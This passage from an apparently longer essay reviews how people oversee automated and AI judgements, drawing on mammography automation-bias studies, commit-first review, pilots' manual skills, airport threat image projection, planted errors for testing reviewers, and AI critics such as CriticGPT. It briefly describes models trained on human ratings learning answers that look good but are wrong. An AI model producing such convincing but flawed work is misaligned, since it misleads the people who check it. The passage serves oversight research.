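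Some evidence also supports Allegheny's overrides. Saxena and Guha cite a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. It is theoretical, but it is needed to find out what the overrides add. The two findings are also compatible, since staff with the tool could have treated families more equally than either staff or the tool would have alone. But more equal treatment doesn't show that staff chose the right scores to override.

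None of these studies shows how overruling a score affected children. Agencies could start by recording each team's first judgement, the score and the final decision, then following every child through hospital records, including children they didn't investigate. Comparing overruled cases with the rest would mislead, because caseworkers overrule scores when they know something unusual about the family. An agency could avoid this problem by assigning cases at random to supervisors who differ in how readily they approve overrides. If children with the same scores came to less harm under the more permissive supervisors, the overrides would probably be helping.

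## Mammogram readers and the moment the AI's opinion appears

When a caseworker overrules a risk score, her agency may never find out whether she was right. Breast screening gives clearer feedback because a missed cancer often shows up within a year or two, so researchers can count how many cancers radiologists catch with and without AI. They have also begun to test whether the timing of the AI's opinion matters.

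In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for relying on AI is a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that screening missed were later found in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the trial only had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval that reached 18% higher.

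*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in their list of cases and next to the images. For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first. Radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the scan themselves. They therefore saw part of the AI's opinion before deciding and part of it afterwards. The researchers showed the score early because they hoped radiologists would search harder when it was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low.

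The radiologists often overruled the AI. It labelled about 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and they were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. False alarms were about as common with AI (772) as without it (765), so the radiologists' willingness to disagree probably spared many healthy women further tests.

The 80.5% measures the radiologists, the AI and the sorting rule together, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same scans alone. Figures from Denmark suggest the AI contributed a lot. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first radiologist to read a scan there caught 63.7% of cancers, and double reading caught 73.9%.

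The result also doesn't show whether working with AI changed the radiologists. Before each session they rolled a die to choose between scans from the AI group and the other group, so they did about half of their sessions without AI. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every scan wouldn't get this practice reading without it. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says her team is now running the AI on the other group's scans to study how AI affects radiologists' own performance.

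### Readers who received wrong advice

Because the AI was usually right, the trial offers little evidence about what radiologists do when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested this by giving 27 radiologists some wrong advice on purpose. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, and a supposed AI suggested a rating for each scan. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

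Three years later, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented patients, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The trainees chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

| Study | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
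|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but wrong advice hurt even the very experienced radiologists in the first and hardly affected the advanced trainees in the second. The type of error may explain this difference. A slightly wrong rating of a blurry image is much harder to notice than the errors in the second study, where the wrong risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points off and anyone who understood the written findings could see that they didn't fit. The advanced trainees' median confidence in these estimates was 1 out of 5, compared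 with 3 for the early-stage trainees.

A real AI's mistakes are a fairer test. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these when they worked alone and 39% when they could see that the AI had marked nothing there.

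Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47). When the AI is right, it can improve the readers' search. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment with 12 radiologists in which readers with AI spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours.

The British readers coped better with false alarms. Of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Perhaps a mark with a low score reassured them about a spot they would otherwise have found suspicious. But they always did the unaided round first, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience of reading with AI. Radiologists who use the system every day might learn where it fails or come to trust it even more.

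Less experienced readers may be worse at dismissing the AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) told nine radiologists to look at the AI's marks first when searching brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Trainees confidently dismissed 63% of the AI's false findings when they read the scans without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. The most experienced radiologists dismissed 63% either way. Two radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted. More skill at reading scans won't remove that incentive.

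Laboratory results like these can't show how often such errors happen in a clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes radiologists re-reading 758 scans from routine screening, half of which showed cancer. In the clinic, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy scans. In the study, without AI, they caught 81% and cleared only 67%, presumably because they expected to find more cancer. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. Routine screening already has so few false alarms that AI could hardly reduce them as much there.

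### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is commit-first review, in which the reader records a judgement before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think. They showed 199 people recruited online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

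When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three thinking designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the thinking designs. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the thinking designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other.

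The thinking designs did not make people more accurate overall, because participants rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice. Across all questions, they chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% without them. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that participants' accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%.

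Users found the thinking designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less willing to use them. People who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its review software based on reviewers' preferences might choose badly. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. Buçinca and colleagues did not list speed among their outcomes.

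AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, that is much closer to a radiologist's job than the online carbohydrate task. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong by one category. When the wrong rating appeared first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

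The difference is only four cases out of 180. The two percentages also measure slightly different things, because the first can include cases where the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone, so the real benefit of deciding first may be even smaller. Junior readers did a little better when they decided first (38.3% against 41.7%), but they still gave up correct answers more often than their seniors did (28.3%). With only six readers, the study can't rule out a useful effect, but it does show that people don't always stand by an answer they have written down.

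Pesapane still recommends the practice in an opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calling it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His study gives this advice only weak support. He also tells trainees to note each disagreement with the AI, so that after a year they know where it fails on their own patients. This seems useful whichever opinion comes first.

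ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used a stricter arrangement that kept readers from changing their minds alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists never saw the AI's opinion during their own reading. If the AI gave a scan a high enough score, radiologists discussed it at a meeting, even if nobody had found it suspicious. As a result, an inattentive reader could not dismiss the AI's warning or rely on the lack of one to clear a scan.

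But this independence may lead readers to find fewer cancers. Hernström and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study, one reader plus AI found only about 4–5% more cancers than double reading, while their own trial found 29% more. They suggest that showing radiologists the AI's information during the reading may have helped, though the studies also used different software. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to one arrangement or the other, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

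People can also trust their own first answer too much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as more independent of their own evidence than was true, although both came partly from the same image. Asking people to write down an answer first could make this worse, especially if that answer is likely to be wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

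### Explanations as an aid

In Pesapane's study, a heatmap that showed which part of the image had influenced the AI made far more difference than the timing of the AI's rating. The heatmap roughly halved the share of cases in which wrong advice misled readers, to 17.8% when the rating came first and 17.2% when it came second.

This result needs careful interpretation for two reasons. First, the radiologists always read with heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so they had already seen the scans twice, though at least a month apart. Second, the researchers altered the ratings by hand, but the heatmaps came from the AI model itself. If a heatmap still reflected the model's original rating, its mismatch with the altered rating could have revealed the error. A model that was really mistaken would produce a heatmap that fitted its mistake, so readers would not have this clue.

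Other results are less encouraging. A study by Jabbour's team, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. Explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy, which was 61.7% without them and 63.9% with them. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations immediately followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which areas the AI relied on, but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

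Changing people's attitudes may not work either. In a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to prime radiologists with different attitudes towards AI before they read mammograms, but this made no significant difference to their errors.

### A thousand scans, two orders

An example with partly invented figures shows what a hospital would gain and lose from commit-first review. Suppose it tests a radiologist on 1,000 scans, and the AI's advice is wrong on 100. If she sees the advice first, she follows 36 of the 100 wrong suggestions, as in Pesapane's study, and wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 right ones. She takes 25 seconds per scan, the median for the British readers when the AI showed no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

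Commit-first review takes longer because she has to read every scan without help before checking the advice. In the aneurysm study, reading without AI took about a third longer than reading with the AI's marks shown first (179 seconds against 136). At that rate, her own reading would take 33 seconds, and looking at the advice would add two more, for a total of 35.

The table includes two versions of commit-first review. In the first, committing first hardly affects her decisions, as in Pesapane's study. In the second, she follows a quarter fewer wrong suggestions, the same relative fall as in the meal experiment. But she also becomes more sceptical of good advice and rejects 8% of it.

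| Arrangement | AI errors caught (of 100) | Right advice rejected (of 900) | Right decisions (of 1,000) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 64 | 45 | 919 | 417 |
| Commit-first, small effect | 66 | 45 | 921 | 583 |
| Commit-first, large effect | 73 | 72 | 901 | 583 |

The version that catches the most errors has the fewest right decisions. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Commit-first review then increases the number of right decisions only if

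e × (rise in catch rate) > (1 − e) × (rise in false alarm rate).

When e is 10%, the catch rate has to rise by more than nine percentage points for each percentage point increase in the false alarm rate. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI gets better.

But mistakes are not equally serious. If the nine extra errors she catches are missed cancers and the 27 extra rejections only bring healthy women back for another test, many hospitals would accept the exchange. The exchange would be bad if some of the rejected advice had correctly identified cancer.

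Cancer is far rarer in routine screening than in a test set like this. About 8 in 1,000 women in the Swedish trial had it. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI gave its top score to 80% of cancers. At that rate, the radiologist would have to find one or two cancers per 1,000 scans without a strong warning. If commit-first review raised her catch rate for these from 39% to 71%, the two rates in the British study, she would find about one more cancer in every 2,000 scans, for roughly five and a half extra hours of work. That would be well worth it, but the estimate assumes that she sticks to her first answer after seeing that the AI found nothing, which the radiologists in Pesapane's study often didn't do.

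The extra time could also be much shorter. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast radiologists, cites a mammography study in which reading took about as long with AI (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds). If seeing the AI's advice first saves no time, deciding first adds only the few seconds needed to record an answer.

### Skill over months

These experiments on commit-first review measured the decisions people made on the day and did not test whether deciding first preserves their skills. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes. Pesapane's radiologists worked in sessions at least a month apart, but the researchers only compared their answers under different conditions. For radiologists, the evidence shows that deciding first had little effect on their decisions.

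Commit-first review still plausibly preserves skill. A radiologist who has to search the whole image before she sees any marks keeps practising the search, and she can compare her answer with the AI's straight away. The Polish endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate fell after their hospitals introduced AI, had no such routine when the AI was on. But a radiologist who knows that the AI will check the scan next may hurry through her first reading, and careless practice may not preserve much skill.

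A better reason to use commit-first review now is that it records what readers think before the AI influences them. A hospital could compare these first answers with later diagnoses to see whether its radiologists were getting worse, without switching the AI off. It wouldn't need to do this for every scan. If committing first takes ten extra seconds, doing it on a random 100 of every 1,000 scans would add about 17 minutes. The software should choose these scans and hide the risk score as well as the marks, because a low score can also make a reader search less carefully.

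The Swedish trial may already hold some evidence about skill, since its radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI for 20 months. Researchers could check whether the share of cancers the radiologists caught without AI changed over that time. A direct test would be to randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and after a year compare how well the two groups read scans without it.

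## Airline pilots and airport screeners: practice by hand and planted threats

The aviation industry has worked for decades to keep people fit to supervise machines. Airlines let pilots switch off the automation and fly by hand, and regulators require them to prove their skills in a simulator. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check, then record how many each person finds. Employers of AI reviewers could copy either idea.

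### Which flying skills last

On most flights the autopilot moves the controls, while a flight management computer tracks where the plane is and where it should go next. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours to see what they could still do without these systems. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

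These pilots had mostly kept their physical skill, although Bainbridge had expected such skill to fade without use. When they flew an arrival by hand, without the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference could be chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying by hand without that display.

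The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate with charts and radio beacons instead of the navigation computer. Nearly all of them could still operate the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven missed the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. The errors typically came from failing to look at the chart, work out where the plane was and decide what came next.

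The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter. Five didn't check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. These pilots were much better at noticing a problem than at diagnosing it, and diagnosis is a large part of any overseer's job.

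About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may keep their navigation skill, while those who don't may lose it. That would be good news for overseers, but the correlation could also mean that some pilots are less attentive in general. The study had only 16 volunteers. Nobody had tested them years earlier, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

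### Rules and training for manual flying

American rules already treat the two kinds of skill differently. As Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by looking out of the window, but may not fly on instruments after six months' inactivity. These rules do little to protect airline pilots' skills, because airline pilots fly all the time. The pilots in the study had averaged 623 hours in the past year, yet none practised navigating without the computer. A requirement that AI reviewers have handled a certain number of cases recently would have the same problem.

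The main guidance on the subject from the US regulator, the FAA, is *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers manual flying, managing automation and monitoring. The FAA lists it as active, but it recommends practices to airlines and does not impose new rules. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying because crews had persistent weaknesses in managing automation.

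Pilots must also pass recurrent simulator checks, but these use standard scenarios that pilots can largely predict. A press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), describes an earlier experiment in which Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form.

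Less predictable training may help pilots handle surprises. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a trial in which 20 airline pilots learned manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft. Those whose training was less predictable handled the throttle and airspeed better in a surprise situation. According to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, airline training has always included emergencies, and some programmes may include unexpected events.

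The evidence that pilots' current practice does much good is weaker. In the 2014 study, pilots who said they practised hand-flying did not fly measurably better than the others, and those who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The study had only 16 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A regulator who wants pilots ready for surprises still has better evidence for varying the drills than for adding more of the same.

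### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners have a different problem. They do their task all day, but almost none of the bags contain a weapon.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage search in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the loss of attention that makes people approve more dangerous commands late in a session, because it depends on how often targets appear rather than how long someone has been working.

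Searchers who rarely find a target give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image. They also want more evidence before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one but not reliably worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The average drop in willingness may be exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger drops.

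Signal detection theory shows how large the damage can be. Let d be how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and c how strict they are about raising an alarm. Under the usual assumptions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

catch rate = Φ(d/2 − c), false alarm rate = Φ(−d/2 − c).

A screener with d = 2 who favours neither answer (c = 0) catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless items. If the same screener demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm (c = 0.8), the false alarm rate falls to about 4%, but they catch only 58% of targets. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items has not changed. Demanding more evidence makes sense when targets are very rare, because most of their alarms would otherwise be false.

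Professionals do not seem to be immune, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between them and novices. The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a smartphone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person reviewing an AI's work who often sees made-up citations could be excellent at catching them and still miss a much rarer error, such as a reversed minus sign.

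*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of these misses disappear if people can correct their last answer, because they had pressed "no" too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that correction doesn't work for harder searches. An undo button would therefore help a reviewer who clicked too fast, but probably not one who never saw the error.

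Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven that Wolfe's group tried improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people whether they had been right, but false alarms also rose.

Bursts of frequent targets helped professionals too. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport agents searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. The agents got better at finding weapons during the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. In other experiments, according to Chen and Howe, the benefit wore off over a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread the extra targets through the working day.

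### How airports plant threats

Airports plant fake threats using threat image projection, or TIP, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a planted threat and records their catch rates.

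The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors.

Planted threats are meant to make targets less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance, and the evidence is best for measurement. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, though an earlier study found a link in only one of its two datasets. Screeners also found a larger share of the planted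 threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted threats doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real ones.

Researchers also use these data to study attention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study of planted threats in which airport screeners became worse at detecting them after only ten minutes when their workload was high.

It is less certain whether planted threats make people better at finding real ones. Maguire and Dunn wrote an early test plan for the FAA to answer this question, but the clearest recent evidence comes from students looking for letters on a screen. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added extra targets, with feedback, to a search in which real targets were rare. In one of their experiments, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%,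 with no significant change in false alarms.

However, the benefit depended on the type of target planted. When people searched for a T or an O and every planted letter was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a similar experiment suggested why. People looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't search more of the screen. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets have to look like the real ones.

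Chen and Howe had less success with a simulated breast-screening task. They compared double reading with a single reader who saw many planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, both the catch rate and the false alarm rate rose, and they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 13 people read the images under both arrangements, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest benefit. Still, if a hospital or software company plants errors, the planted errors may work partly by making people more suspicious of everything.

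### Recognisable fakes and pressure on screeners

Screeners have reported finding some planted threats because they looked artificial. To test how much this matters, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images with planted threats to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, such as a bomb askew beside a neatly placed laptop and belt, which made it easier to find. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice the oddity only after they have seen the threat.

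Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the misaligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, a small difference. Leaving out the easy images, which had little else in the bag, had a much larger effect, lowering the catch rate by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. The researchers suggest planting more threats in cluttered bags, which would also make odd-looking fakes rarer. Another option is to prepare whole images in advance and discard the unrealistic ones, but this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

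Screeners may also memorize the fake threats. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library had about 1,000 images, which showed each item from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Catch rates rose over the four years, but this may be because screeners recognized images they had seen before rather than because they improved.

Screeners can also raise their score by flagging more bags, since the score counts only the planted threats they find. At an airport, every false alarm means another bag to search and a longer queue. Someone reviewing an AI's output may face no such consequence for rejecting too much, because the work just goes back to the AI. An employer would therefore have to measure the false alarm rate, either by planting known good outputs too or by carefully checking a sample of rejections.

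The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and many of them have to pass a recertification before they may screen bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Some screeners probably find this stressful, but neither of these two studies measured stress. Regular feedback can also motivate people, especially when they might otherwise never learn whether they had caught anything.

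### How many planted errors are enough

An employer who uses such scores to judge people needs to know how reliable the scores are. Suppose an employer plants ten errors to find out whether a reviewer catches 80% of the AI's errors or only 60%. If she catches eight, her true rate could still be 60%, because a reviewer with that rate would catch at least eight 17% of the time.

The typical error in a measured catch rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of planted errors. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, that is about 13 percentage points, which is large compared with the 20-point difference the employer is looking for.

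With 25 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 91%, which only just excludes 60%. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% will score below 80% almost four times in ten, and the interval will then include 60%. It is safer for the employer to fix a pass mark in advance and plant enough errors that reviewers who catch 60% rarely pass and those who catch 80% rarely fail.

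| Planted errors | Pass mark | A 60% reviewer passes | An 80% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 | 7% | 9% |
| 60 | 43 | 4% | 4% |

So the employer needs about 60 planted errors. If 3% of cases contain one, the reviewer has to check 2,000 cases, which takes eight weeks at 50 a day. Comparing two reviewers takes longer because both scores are uncertain. If one catches 80% of planted errors and the other 60%, each would need about 80 planted errors for the employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

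Real differences between screeners may be much smaller than 20 points. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reliability rises with the number of planted threats. At their airport, screeners needed 125 planted threats on average for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication, 214 for 0.8, and 481 for 0.9. At catch rates of around 90%, these figures imply that most screeners' true rates were within about five points of the average.

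Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that affect someone's job. As catch rates rose, screeners became harder to tell apart by their scores, and in the last half-year 82% of them had not seen enough planted threats for their scores to be that reliable. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommends pooling plenty of data and using a large, representative library of threats.

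An employer who only wants to know how well a team is doing can test each person far less. Sixty reviewers could each see one planted error. If they caught 48 in total, the team's estimated catch rate would be 80%, with an interval from 68% to 88%. The employer wouldn't need to score individuals, which would also remove much of the reason for stress.

### Planting errors in AI work

Whoever plants an error has to be certain that it is one. This is fairly easy in software, where an engineer can change a working program so that it fails a test, then hide the test from the reviewer. A hospital can use old scans of women who were later found to have cancer, and a mathematician can weaken a formal theorem. Child-welfare agencies would find it harder. They could plant a factual mistake, such as a score calculated from another family's records, but they can't plant a mistaken decision to investigate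 a family when nobody knows what the right decision was.

The planted errors also need to resemble the AI's own. The experiment with Ts and Os suggests that a reviewer who keeps finding planted arithmetic mistakes will get better at finding those, but perhaps not other kinds. The best errors to plant are probably ones that earlier reviewers missed. Employers would have to keep adding new ones, since each new model may fail differently. They would also have to avoid planting errors that stand out as the crooked bomb did, such as a faulty line of code in a noticeably different style from the lines around it.

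Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people heard after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. A reviewer should therefore probably hear which planted errors she caught or missed, but not get confirmation after every harmless approval.

Planted errors must also be harmless. Airport software removes the fake threat and shows the bag again, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test never ran. That test is the largest recent use of planted errors in AI review described here, but it included only one planted command per person, so it couldn't show whether regular planting would keep people attentive.

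### Practising without the AI

People can practise by hand only on tasks they can still do without the AI. A radiologist can read a scan and a developer can fix a bug alone, but no mathematician could practise by writing a proof of over a thousand pages that nobody had managed to find. A mathematician could still practise the remaining human part of the job, for example by writing down what the formal theorem should state before looking at the AI's version.

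The pilots' results suggest which programming skills need the most practice. Typing code may be like steering, a skill that comes back quickly, whereas working out why a program misbehaves is more like diagnosing a false airspeed. If so, a developer who writes an easy function by hand every Friday is mostly practising the wrong skill. She would do better to work on unfamiliar faults without the AI and without knowing beforehand what kind of fault to expect. The two jobs are very different, but the analogy fits the trial in which developers who learned with AI did worst on debugging.

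Casner and colleagues add that pilots retain their flying skills only if they mastered them first, and that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back on basic training. Occasional practice might therefore be enough for a senior developer who spent ten years debugging by hand, but not for a junior colleague who has always had an AI to do it.

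## AI critics and debates that help people judge AI work

Manual practice and planted errors help less when the work is beyond the overseer's ability. AI researchers propose using other AI systems to help the person judge such work. They call this scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve as fast as the AI being checked.

The idea of AI critics comes from a problem with training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't see a flaw, the model may learn to give answers that look good but are wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued that a second AI could help by criticising the answers, because checking a criticism is usually easier than thinking of it. A programmer who would never have noticed a bug may recognise it once somebody points to the line.

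### One judgement with an AI critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which someone asked ChatGPT to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full address started with "/safedir". That check looks right, and a busy reviewer might well approve it.

An AI critic called CriticGPT then read the request and the code. It quoted the line containing the check and commented that the check was insecure because users could get around it with a similarly named folder.

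The reviewer can test this comment without trusting the critic. She creates a folder called "/safedir-private", puts a file in it and runs the function on that file. The function opens the file because its path starts with "/safedir", which confirms that the critic is right and the code is faulty. If the critic had not flagged that line, she would have had to find the problem by reading the code herself.

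### What the first critics added

Saunders and colleagues asked paid raters to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms written by an AI and could adopt, edit or ignore them. One flawed summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it took place in a video game.

Raters who had the AI's help listed about 50% more flaws. To check that they weren't just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had written these summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%). The critic was the same model that had written the AI summaries, so a model can help people find faults in its own work.

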